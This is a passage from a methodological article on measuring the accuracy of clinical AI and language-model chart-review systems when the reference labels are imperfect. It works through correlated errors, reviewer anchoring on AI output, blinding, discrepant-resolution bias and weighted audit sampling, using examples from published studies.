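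Adjudicators make mistakes too. In *Beyond human gold standards*, two people and an adjudicator classified 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials by whether the trial tested a drug. Abstracts are much shorter than health records, but a later check prompted by language models still found 38 wrong labels, 37 of which wrongly classed a trial as a drug trial. Most of the labels the models flagged came from abstracts on which the two reviewers had disagreed, so the adjudicator had already considered them. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues, 2026), an expert rechecked 66 articles for their data-sharing policy after double extraction and adjudication. The expert corrected 21, often because of how people had interpreted the definition rather than because they had missed something.

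A third reviewer with the same instructions and documents is unlikely to expose an error that the first two share. Evaluators have a better chance of finding one if they give the new reviewer information that the first two lacked, such as outside records, a laboratory result or an interview with the patient, and include some charts on which the first two agreed. The new reviewer should not see the system's output, which could influence the answer.

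## When the system and the reference make the same mistakes

In the earlier calculations, label errors never raised measured sensitivity, because the system's errors were independent of them. If the system and the labels tend to be wrong about the same patients, label errors can raise measured sensitivity, because shared errors count as correct. A case that both miss counts as a true negative, and a non-case that both call positive counts as a true positive.

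### Early disease that both tend to miss

Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer, 700 at an advanced stage and 300 at an early one. The system and the registry are both more likely to identify an advanced cancer than an early one. Within each stage, their errors are independent, and the registry lists no one without the cancer.

| | Advanced (700) | Early (300) | All cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
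| Found by the system | 665 (95%) | 150 (50%) | 815 |
| Listed in the registry | 665 (95%) | 60 (20%) | 725 |
| Both | about 632 | 30 | about 662 |

The system's true sensitivity is 81.5%, but its measured sensitivity is 662 / 725 = 91.3%. The measured figure is higher because more than nine in ten of the registry's cases are advanced, and the system is good at finding advanced cases. It finds only 56% of the 275 unlisted cases, which the evaluator can't see.

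Measured PPV is still too low, even though the same registry overstates the share of cases the system finds. If the system also flags 495 people without the cancer, its true PPV is 62.2%, but its measured PPV is 50.5% because the 153 unlisted cases it found count as false positives.

The inflation can be larger when the labels miss more cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference misses half of all cases and has no false positives. If the test results have a correlation of 0.4 with the reference results among people with the disease, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 96%.

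### Other sources of shared errors

Errors also coincide when the system and the reference use the same evidence. If a doctor writes the wrong diagnosis in a discharge summary, a language model and an abstractor who read the summary will probably both accept that diagnosis. Such shared errors can raise measured PPV above the true value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that two tests can be assumed conditionally independent only if they have different biological bases. In health records, the nearest equivalent is to check a note-reading system against something other than notes, such as a new examination of the patient.

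*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) re-examined the study behind the US emergency authorization of BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 antigen test. In that study, the antigen test's sensitivity was 84.6% when measured against PCR, a laboratory test for viral genetic material. But PCR misses some infections, often because the swab picked up no virus, and an antigen test on a swab from the same place will then usually miss them too. If PCR finds 90% of infections and has no false positives, the antigen test's true sensitivity was between 76.1% and 80%, and it would have found at most about 40% of the infections that PCR missed.

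A system can also learn the reference's mistakes. A model trained on registry entries learns which patients the registry tends to list, and developers often test it on more entries from the same registry. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, describe this danger but did not find it in their own data. Their model had learned to detect knee osteoarthritis from the labels in a public X-ray collection. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees regraded 50 test images and disagreed with the original label on 28. The model agreed with the original label on 17 of those 28 (61%), compared with 18 of the other 22 (82%). If it had learned the collection's errors, it should have agreed with the original labels more often on the disputed images. But the researchers had chosen the images to include a set number of each kind of model error, so this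 result is weak evidence of how often models learn label errors.

Language models may make the same errors, which matters now that researchers use them to produce reference labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4, Llama and paid online workers label the topics in 200 excerpts from community conversations. Llama's average F1 was 0.44 against the workers' labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's, so it would have looked more accurate with GPT-4 as the reference. The topics were a matter of judgment, though, so the gap doesn't prove that the models were wrong.

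### Adding shared errors to the formulas

Statisticians describe the dependence with two covariances, one for cases and one for non-cases:

- c₁ = (share of cases that the system flags and the reference labels positive) − Se × a
- c₀ = (share of non-cases that the system flags and the reference labels positive) − (1 − Sp) × (1 − b)

Both are 0 under conditional independence and positive when errors tend to coincide. As *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* sets out, the share of all patients who are positive on both is then

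π × (Se × a + c₁) + (1 − π) × ((1 − Sp) × (1 − b) + c₀).

Compared with independence, this share is larger by K = π × c₁ + (1 − π) × c₀. The share of patients who are negative on both grows by the same K. Each measured value therefore equals the one from the independent-error formulas plus a correction:

| Measure | Add |
|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity | K / share of patients with a positive label |
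| Measured specificity | K / share of patients with a negative label |
| Measured PPV | K / share of patients flagged |
| Measured NPV | K / share of patients not flagged |

If errors in the cancer example were independent, about 591 cases would appear on both lists, but the actual number is 662. If the population is 100,000, those 71 extra patients add 9.8 points to measured sensitivity (71 / 725) and 5.4 points to measured PPV (71 / 1,310). They add less than 0.1 points to specificity, because over 99,000 people have a negative label.

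When a hidden factor such as stage divides the cases into two groups, c₁ is the product of the two groups' shares, the difference in the system's sensitivity between the groups, and the same difference for the reference. Here, c₁ = 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.071. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that covariance is largest when the factor has two levels and affects both tests very strongly. If the system found early and advanced cancers equally well, c₁ would be 0 and its measured sensitivity would be correct, no matter how many early cancers the registry missed.

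False entries in the registry have the opposite effect. If this registry also listed 88 people without cancer, and the system was no more likely to flag them than other non-cases, measured sensitivity would fall from 91.3% to 81.5%. This equals the true value only because the two errors happen to cancel. Removing the false entries without adding the missing cases would make the estimate worse.

### How far measured accuracy can be from the truth

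Evaluators rarely know c₁ and c₀, but their possible values are limited. The number of patients on both of two lists can't exceed the length of the shorter list. It also can't be less than the combined length of the lists minus the number of patients available. These limits give bounds that hold for any dependence between the system and the reference.

Chavoshi and colleagues, whose simulations assumed independent errors, also worked through an example of such bounds with 10,000 patients and a prevalence of 30%. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for the labels and both 80% for the system.

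| | Cases (3,000) | Non-cases (7,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 2,700 | 700 | 3,400 |
| Flagged by the system | 2,400 | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| Largest possible overlap | 2,400 | 700 | 3,100 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 |

Measured sensitivity is the number of patients whom both the system and the reference label positive, divided by the 3,400 positive reference labels, and it must lie between 61.8% and 91.2%. Both label between 4,900 and 5,900 patients negative, so measured specificity, which divides that number by the 6,600 negative reference labels, lies between 74.2% and 89.4%. If the errors were independent, measured sensitivity would be 67.6% and measured specificity would be 77.3%.

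In general, the highest possible measured sensitivity is

[π × min(Se, a) + (1 − π) × min(1 − Sp, 1 − b)] / [π × a + (1 − π) × (1 − b)],

and the lowest is

[π × max(0, Se + a − 1) + (1 − π) × max(0, 1 − Sp − b)] / [π × a + (1 − π) × (1 − b)].

The bounds for specificity come from swapping the roles of cases and non-cases.

Chavoshi and colleagues give the same lower bounds, but their upper bounds are 81.6% for sensitivity and 95.2% for specificity. They divided by the system's 3,800 positives and 6,200 negatives instead of the labels' 3,400 and 6,600, which gives the highest possible measured PPV and NPV. The mistake understates how much shared errors can raise measured sensitivity, since a system that finds 80% of cases could appear to find 91%.

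Neither extreme is likely. The upper bound requires the system to flag every non-case wrongly labeled positive, and the lower bound requires the system's errors and the label errors to overlap as little as possible. The errors may overlap less if, for example, the registry relies on pathology reports and the system reads clinic notes, because each source covers patients missing from the other. Where both rely on the same notes, the upper half of the range is more plausible.

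Shared errors also undermine attempts to work backwards from a measured score to the true one. Obradović gives an example in which half of the patients have the condition, the labels are 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and the test's measured sensitivity and specificity are also 90%. If errors are independent, the test must be perfect, and every disagreement is a labelling error. If errors can coincide, the test's true sensitivity and specificity could each be as low as 80%. The data are consistent with either possibility. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of two standard corrections that assume independence. Both failed when the covariances were not close to zero. A developer who uses such a correction to defend a system therefore needs a reason to think that the system's errors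 and the labels' errors are unrelated.

### How an imitator can beat a better system

Errors that a system shares with the reference can change which of two systems has the higher measured PPV, whereas independent label errors normally don't. Suppose a registry lists 700 of 1,000 cases and no non-cases. One system has learned to reproduce the registry's labels, while the other finds listed and unlisted cases equally well.

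| | Imitator | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Listed cases found (of 700) | 665 | 630 |
| Unlisted cases found (of 300) | 35 | 270 |
| Non-cases flagged | 300 | 300 |
| True sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Measured sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| True PPV | 70% | 75% |
| Measured PPV | 66.5% | 52.5% |

The imitator has better scores than the other system when both are measured against the registry, even though its true scores are worse. A hospital that relied on the registry would choose the imitator and miss 200 more patients.

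Such reversals require one system to share the reference's errors much more than the other does. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Evaluators can create this situation by comparing a model trained on registry labels with a general-purpose language model that has never seen them. If the trained model scores higher, they should check some cases missing from the registry before concluding that it is better.

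### Reviewers who see the system's answer first

Chart review can introduce shared errors even when the reviewer and the system would have made different errors independently. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so a reviewer who sees the system's answer may adopt its mistakes. The evaluator then scores the system against labels that the system's own output influenced.

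Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 workers. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a topic counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although its answers were the same. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce the overlap between their labels and GPT-4's. The workers also agreed with one another more when they saw suggestions. The share of GPT-4's topics that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the interface highlighted them. High agreement between reviewers who saw the same suggestion therefore doesn't show that their labels are correct.

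Some of that rise may be real improvement, because a suggestion can remind people of a topic they overlooked. The workers were also not experts, and experts might resist wrong suggestions better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own original estimates did, and more when time was short. Their accuracy improved overall, but in 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of these changes.

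Baltay and colleagues avoided that problem by recording each answer immediately before and after the AI's output appeared. Their 51 participants, all high-school students, judged the same 50 knee X-rays. Scored against the original labels, the students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the output. But most of the net gain came from 23 images that the expert panel considered impossible to classify as yes or no. On the 27 clear images, scored against the panel, the students changed 61 wrong answers to right ones and 40 right answers to wrong ones. Part of their apparent improvement was therefore closer agreement with the labels in the collection that had trained the model. The panel is also an imperfect reference, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images.

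Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial from Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse on six invented cases than those who received sound advice.

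But AI assistance can also make labels much better. When Neuse and colleagues had clinicians correct a model's output instead of searching the charts themselves, 89% of their answers matched the reference, up from 68%. This is a good reason to use AI to build a research database, but not to score the same model against the resulting labels.

Suppose a system is right about 90% of patients and wrong about 10%. A reviewer who sees its answers corrects half of its mistakes, leaves the other half, and adds none, so 5% of the labels are wrong. The system's measured accuracy is then 95%. A second reviewer works without seeing the system's answers and also gets 5% of the labels wrong, but these errors are independent of the system's. Against this second set of labels, which is as accurate as the first, the system's measured accuracy is 86%.

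### Blinding the reviewers

The remedy is blinding, which means hiding all of the system's output from the people who decide the labels, including its flag, score, explanation and highlighted passages. In the SCRIBE study of lung cancer recurrence, the review of false positives began from evidence the model had quoted, which may have made its flags more persuasive.

Reviewers can also guess the system's answer from how evaluators select the charts, for example if every chart comes from the flagged list. Evaluators should mix flagged and unflagged charts in random order and not disclose the proportions. Baltay and colleagues kept their panel unaware of the original labels, the model's predictions, the students' answers and one another's ratings. They also added ten images, chosen to include more borderline cases, to make the panel less inclined to treat every image as a plain yes or no.

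Blinding also prevents reviewers from rejecting the system's correct answers because they distrust AI. Blinding is hard once a hospital has started using the system, since the chart may contain its alerts and the tests that doctors ordered in response. Evaluators can avoid this by using records from before the launch, or by running the system without showing clinicians its alerts. Neither approach prevents errors that come from the record itself, because a blinded reviewer who reads the same mistaken discharge summary as the system can still make the same mistake.

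Evaluators who want reviewers to benefit from the system's evidence can show it after the reviewers have committed to an answer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI decisions, hid the system labels and the study arm from its annotators and let them write their own correction before seeing a model's draft. In a chart review, evaluators should keep both the original and revised answers, and report how many answers moved towards the system's and how many moved away.

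## Re-reviewing only the disagreements

Reviewing only the patients on whom a system disagrees with the reference can make the system look better than it is, even if the reviewers are blinded. Many evaluators handle doubtful labels this way. They score the system, have experts review the charts of its apparent false positives and false negatives, change any label the experts reject, and recalculate the scores. Laboratory researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

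Re-reviewing only the disagreements takes little expert time, because experts may have to read just 40 or 50 charts in a study of 1,000 patients. It also finds real errors in the labels, as it did in the audits of lung cancer recurrences and New Zealand strokes. The problem is with the recalculated scores.

### Why the scores can only rise

Reviewers who see only disagreements can make two kinds of change. If a flagged patient with a negative label turns out to have the condition, a false positive becomes a true positive. If an unflagged patient with a positive label turns out not to have it, a false negative becomes a true negative. Both changes turn a disagreement into an agreement, and nothing can turn an agreement into a disagreement. With *x* changes of the first kind and *y* of the second,

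corrected PPV = (TP + x) / (TP + FP)

corrected sensitivity = (TP + x) / (TP + x + FN − y).

Re-reviewing only the disagreements cannot lower the measured sensitivity, PPV, specificity or NPV, however bad the reviewers are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), points out that even resolving them by coin flip would improve agreement.

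The guidance also gives an example with 220 people, in which the true status of each person is known:

| New test | Reference | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 true cases, a sensitivity of 86.3%. Measured against the reference, its sensitivity is 40 / 44 = 90.9%, which is too high because both tests miss the same six cases. If a perfect reviewer examines the nine disagreements, five people become true positives and three become true negatives, so the corrected sensitivity is 45 / 46 = 97.8%. The review increases the overestimate from about 5 percentage points to more than 11.

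### Care-facility residents in Maryland

*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could use hospital admission notes to identify patients who had lived in a long-term care facility during the past year. Hospitals want to know this because up to half of residents carry drug-resistant bacteria. The researchers ran the model on notes from the University of Maryland Medical System (UMMS), revised its instructions to address its mistakes, and then ran it on 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins Hospital. A single research assistant had labeled each Hopkins note.

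| | Labeled as a resident | Labeled as not a resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 41 | 86 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 978 | 981 |
| Total | 48 | 1,019 | 1,067 |

The measured PPV was 52% and sensitivity was 94%. The researchers reread the 44 notes on which the model and the label disagreed, and concluded that the label was wrong for 35 of the 41 false positives and 2 of the 3 false negatives. Changing those labels would give 80 true positives, 6 false positives, 1 false negative and 980 true negatives, which would raise PPV to 93% and sensitivity to 99%.

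Goodman and colleagues did not adjust their published estimates because they had not reread the notes where the model and the label agreed. The table below shows what the estimates would be if some of those agreements were wrong.

| | PPV | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 52% | 94% | 96% |
| Disagreements corrected | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Also, 10 of the 978 agreed negatives are residents | 93% | 88% | 99% |
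| Instead, 5 of the 45 agreed positives are not residents | 87% | 99% | 99% |

Ten hidden cases is a deliberately pessimistic assumption rather than an estimate. The research assistants missed 35 of the 80 corrected cases that the model flagged. If they missed the same share of the cases it didn't flag, the one they found implies about one more that nobody found. But this calculation rests on a single patient and assumes that the model and the research assistants make errors independently. At UMMS, the model missed one resident because the note used an informal name for the facility, and another because of an acronym. A hurried research assistant could easily miss either for the same reason. Just five hidden cases at Hopkins, about one in every 200 agreed negatives, would put the true sensitivity at 93%, slightly below the published figure.

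The researchers were therefore right not to raise their estimate of sensitivity, but they were more cautious than necessary about PPV. If the rereading was sound, the true PPV is above 52% unless at least 35 of the 45 agreed positives are also wrong, which is hard to believe. They could have settled this by rereading those 45 notes. At their average of 2.5 minutes per note, that would have taken less than two hours, compared with about 41 hours for the 978 agreed negatives.

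The rereading may have favored the model. Goodman and colleagues describe no blinding, and they also checked the model's stated reasons and quotations for the disputed notes, which may have biased the reviewers toward its answers. PPV rose to 93%, but it would have risen to about 76% even if the reviewers had decided each disputed note by coin flip.

Data from UMMS give some support to the corrections, which raise the share of residents at Hopkins from 4.5% to 7.6%. The share at UMMS was 7.5%, and two reviewers there who both read the same 50 notes agreed with a kappa of 0.85. However, the Hopkins patients had all been in intensive care, so the two shares need not match.

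The UMMS results also show why it is risky to assume that the labels are wrong. The researchers traced at least 14 of the 21 apparent false positives there to the model's own mistakes. For example, it counted independent-living retirement communities as care facilities and treated a recommendation for future rehabilitation as a past stay. A developer who assumed that 85% of the false positives were label errors, as at Hopkins, would have wrongly blamed the labels for most of these mistakes.

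UMMS also had a source of information outside the notes, a field in the electronic record. It listed five patients as admitted from a care facility, although the human reviewers had found no sign of this in the patients' notes. The field could be wrong, but if it is right, rereading the notes would probably not find these cases.

### Hundreds of thousands of unreviewed agreements

When the software and the reference labels agree that nearly all patients are negative, a very small error rate among those patients can cancel out a large correction from re-reviewing the disagreements. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The 736,083 images came from a Chinese screening program and were labeled by trained graders. Ophthalmologists who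 could not see the earlier gradings re-examined random samples of the disagreements between the software and the graders, and the researchers applied the resulting error rates to all the disagreements.

The ophthalmologists rejected 63.6% of the positive labels on images the software had called negative, which raised the software's estimated sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%. But no one re-examined the 632,457 images that both the software and the graders had called negative. If 1% of those showed missed disease, the true sensitivity would be about 80%, close to the original estimate. The real rate of missed disease is probably below 1%, because the ophthalmologists found disease in only 5.2% of the disputed images that the software had flagged. But nobody measured that rate, and the graders' program gave a second reading to only a random 15% of negative images.

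That 5.2% also means about 95% of the software's apparent false positives were real errors, so correcting the labels raised its PPV only from 38.6% to about 42%. In this study, label errors may explain much of the disappointing sensitivity but hardly any of the low PPV.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Researchers argued about this method in the 1990s, when laboratories were adopting tests that detect the DNA of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. The established test was to grow the bacterium in culture. The new tests were often positive in people whose cultures were negative, and researchers commonly used a third test to decide which result was correct.

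Alula Hadgu, a statistician, criticized the practice in *The Lancet* in 1996, and in the title of a 1999 paper he called it "biased" and "unscientific". William Miller made a similar case in a 1998 paper subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right". According to Subtil and colleagues, critics object that the method overestimates accuracy in most situations and that it uses the new test to help determine patients' true status. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the Bias Associated with Use of Discrepant Analysis*, also found that the bias was usually upward.

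The second objection is that the test under evaluation helps determine the final label. If the new test and the reference agree, their shared result becomes the final label, and otherwise the third test's result is used. The final label is therefore a majority vote of the three tests. Two systems evaluated this way on the same patients can end up with different "correct" labels, so their corrected scores are not comparable.

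Defenders, including the chlamydia researcher Julius Schachter, replied that culture missed many infections. Without a correction, each infection that only the new test detected would count as a false positive. The uncorrected scores were also biased, often more than the corrected ones. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity of 98% appears to be 67.1% because of errors in the reference. They conclude that either the corrected or the uncorrected figures can be closer to the truth, although the corrected ones are always higher.

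Subtil and colleagues give the defenders some support. In one of their scenarios, based partly on chlamydia studies, 10% of patients are infected and the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reference and the third test each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. If all errors are independent, their formulas give:

| | True value | Uncorrected | After disagreement-only review |
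|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 56% | 94% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% | 89% |

Here the biased method is far better than doing nothing. In the FDA's example it made an overestimate worse, because the new test and the reference had missed many of the same cases. The defenders' argument is therefore weaker when the test and the reference are likely to share errors, as at Hopkins, where the model and the research assistants read the same notes. Even in the favorable case, an evaluator can't tell from the disagreements alone how close the corrected figure is to the truth.

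The critics largely won the argument over statistical method. The FDA convened four of its advisory panels in February 1998 to discuss how to resolve discrepant results, and its 2007 guidance advises against calculating sensitivity and specificity from a table revised in this way. Chlamydia researchers adopted a different rule. In its simplest version, a person counts as infected if at least two of four comparison tests are positive, and the new test's result is not counted. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) examines this rule for biases of its own.

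Laboratory researchers still handle disagreements between tests differently. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3% after further testing of the discrepancies. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test matched the new system's result in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers left the original results unchanged. They reasoned that a third test with its own errors, used only on disagreements, could not establish which result was correct.

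### When false positives get a closer look than misses

The review can also treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. In the SCRIBE study of lung cancer recurrence, a radiologist checked most of the false positives but none of the 39 false negatives. Hoelzle and colleagues attribute these misses as follows:

| Explanation | False negatives |
|---|---|
| The notes given to SCRIBE lacked the evidence | 16 |
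| Model error | 15 |
| The evidence was suspicious but did not meet SCRIBE's criteria | 6 |
| SCRIBE merged several signs of recurrence and gave too early a date | 2 |

None of the explanations for the false negatives was that the registry had wrongly listed a recurrence. The review of false negatives therefore removed no false entries from the labels, whereas the review of false positives could add missing recurrences. This particular imbalance probably did not inflate SCRIBE's measured accuracy, because its measured sensitivity would have gone up if a radiologist had found that some of the 39 listed recurrences were not real.

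A more serious concern is that the two reviews may have applied different standards. A disputed flag could count as correct if the recurrence was "clinically plausible", whereas SCRIBE was instructed not to report a recurrence on the basis of a suspicious scan alone. SCRIBE had marked 22 of the 39 missed recurrences as suspicious. There may well be other patients with suspicious findings whom neither SCRIBE nor the registry counted as having a recurrence. A radiologist might have judged recurrence plausible in some of them too, but nobody checked because SCRIBE and the registry agreed. Adding those recurrences to the labels would have lowered SCRIBE's sensitivity.

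### What evaluators can learn from the disagreements

A careful, blinded review can show that particular labels are wrong. This helps a registry, which can correct those entries whatever happens to the system's score. The review also gives developers real errors to fix, as the UMMS review did.

If reviewers examine every disagreement and judge each one correctly, they can measure the difference in overall accuracy between the system and the labels, but not how accurate either one is. When the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the agreements cannot affect the difference. At Hopkins, the model was right in 37 disagreements and the research assistants in 7. The model classified 30 more of the 1,067 notes correctly, an advantage of 2.8 percentage points.

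PPV requires one more piece of information. If reviewers have checked all the apparent false positives,

true PPV = (false positives that proved to be cases + agreed positives that really are cases) / all flagged patients.

At Hopkins the PPV is (35 + 45 − *w*) / 86, where *w* is the number of agreed positives that are wrong. The 93% is a maximum, and each wrong label among the 45 lowers it by 1.2 points. An evaluator can report the maximum and the PPV for a few plausible values of *w*, or have someone check the agreed positives as well.

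Sensitivity is harder to recover because the missing cases are scattered among all the patients whom neither the system nor the reference identified. To estimate it, evaluators have to review some of those patients too, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend.

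## Drawing an audit sample from the whole population

Evaluators can rarely read the chart of every patient whom neither the system nor the reference identified, but they can read a sample drawn so that every patient has a known chance of selection. This kind of sample can lower a score as well as raise it, unlike a review of only the disagreements.

### The procedure

1. Write down the case definition, including the time period and rules for borderline cases, before anyone sees results.
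2. Divide all patients into groups by the system's result and the reference label.
3. Draw a random sample from every group and record the sampling rate. The rates can differ, but none can be zero.
4. Give the charts to reviewers who can't see the system's output or the reference label.
5. Weight each reviewed patient by the number of patients he or she represents. If reviewers read one chart in 50 from a group, each of those patients counts as 50.
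6. Calculate the scores from the weighted counts, with confidence intervals that allow for the sampling.

For example, the weighted estimate of sensitivity is

Se = total weight of flagged cases / total weight of all cases.

Applied to the 100,000 records and the registry that lists 70% of true cases and 0.2% of non-cases, the second step gives four groups:

| | In the registry | Not in the registry |
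|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 631 | 764 |
| Not flagged | 267 | 98,338 |

The last group contains 30 of the 100 cases that the system missed. It is also by far the largest group, so evaluators are tempted to skip it.

### Verification bias

Many evaluators review some unflagged patients but forget to weight the results. They might read 50 flagged charts and 50 unflagged ones, put the results in a two-by-two table and calculate sensitivity directly from the counts. This produces verification bias, because the sample contains a much larger share of the flagged patients than of the unflagged ones.

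Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical algorithm that flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers read 50 charts from each group:

| | Cases in the sample | Non-cases in the sample | Weight | Estimated cases | Estimated non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 1 | 2 | 98 | 2 |
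| Not flagged | 3 | 47 | 20 | 60 | 940 |

Without weights, sensitivity is 49 / 52 = 94.2%. With weights, it is 98 / 158 = 62.0%, because each of the three missed cases represents 20 patients. Specificity rises slightly, from 97.9% to 99.8%. PPV and NPV don't change, since each is calculated from only one row of the table.

This correction is the Begg–Greenes method, after the two researchers who worked it out. If τ is the share of all patients whom the system flags, then

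Se = (PPV × τ) / [PPV × τ + (1 − NPV) × (1 − τ)]

Sp = [NPV × (1 − τ)] / [NPV × (1 − τ) + (1 − PPV) × τ].

The system's output for the whole population gives τ, and the reviewed charts give PPV and NPV. The method assumes that, within each row, the reviewed patients are representative of the rest. Random selection ensures this if reviewers can classify every selected patient. The assumption is much less likely to hold when patients decide whether to come in for a test, as in the dementia and amyloidosis trials.

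Weighting removes the bias but can't make up for a small sample. Bhasin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected sensitivity, which is too narrow for an estimate that depends on three missed cases. Their interval for NPV runs from 83.8% to 97.9%, so the algorithm could have missed from 21 to 162 patients. That uncertainty alone would put sensitivity between about 38% and 82%.

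### How much 1,000 unflagged charts can show

Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 1,395 flagged charts in the running example and confirm 129 cases. The estimated PPV is 64.5%, which implies about 900 cases among the flagged patients. The 95% interval is about 58% to 71%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

Reviewers then read 1,000 charts drawn at random from the 98,605 unflagged patients. Each missed case they find represents almost 99 patients. Since the system really missed 100, they should find one on average, but they could easily find none or two:

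| Missed cases found | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 19% | 82% | 59% |

The bound in the first row comes from the "rule of three". If reviewers find no cases in *n* charts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*. With 1,000 charts, that is 0.3% of 98,605, or 296 missed cases, so sensitivity could be as low as 900 / 1,196, or 75%. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no missed cases in 1,000 charts" for a system that might miss a quarter of all patients with the disease.

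A larger random sample narrows the interval for sensitivity, but slowly. If reviewers read 15,000 unflagged charts, they would find about 15 missed cases, and the interval would be roughly 85% to 94%. The review would take 2,350 hours at the 9.4 minutes per patient that Neuse and colleagues measured.

A random sample of all patients, regardless of the system's result, also contains few cases of a rare disease. Bhasin and colleagues point out that 500 random patients would include only about 10 with a disease that affects 2% of people. If the algorithm found 9 of those 10, its sensitivity could be anything from about 60% to nearly 100%. *Maternal Vulnerability Indicators Derived from Free-Text Clinical Documentation in Adolescent Pregnancy* warns that its validation sample had too few patients with some conditions to treat the apparently perfect scores for those conditions as precise. The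 researchers recommend larger samples with more of the rare positives.

### Reading more charts where missed cases are likely

Among unflagged patients, missed cases are more common in those who are in the registry, those whose scores fell just below the system's threshold, and those with a related diagnosis code, drug or test result. Evaluators can sample these groups more heavily and use sampling weights to correct for the oversampling.

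*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of an error rate, but a very variable one when errors are rare. The ideal sample would concentrate on the errors, but nobody knows where they are before the review. Scores and codes are an imperfect guide to them. In a simulation for Australia's central bank (*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, 2025), analysts drew 60 items from each of ten groups and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the estimated sensitivity was 0.014, compared with 0.034 under random sampling.

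Here is one way to divide the same 1,000 unflagged charts. The registry figures are those in the running example, and the split between the other two groups is invented:

| Unflagged patients | Number | Missed cases | Charts read | Cases found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 267 | 70 | 267 | 70 | 1 |
| Not in the registry, but with a near-threshold score or related code | 2,000 | 24 | 400 | about 5 | 5 |
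| Everyone else | 96,338 | 6 | 333 | almost always 0 | 289 |

Most audits of this kind would give a sensitivity between about 89% and 92%, instead of varying between 82%, 90% and 100%. In about one audit in 50, reviewers would find one of the six cases in the last group, and the estimate would fall to around 70%.

The estimate is therefore much more stable, but the guarantee is weaker. If reviewers find no cases in 333 charts from the last group, that group could still contain up to about 860 missed cases, which would put sensitivity at only 48%. To rule out more than 100 missed cases, they would have to read about 2,900 charts from that group and find none. Evaluators who read fewer need another reason to believe that people with low scores, no related codes and no registry entry hardly ever have the disease. That assumption may be reasonable for a cancer that nearly always leaves a pathology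 report, but not for dementia, which doctors often fail to record.

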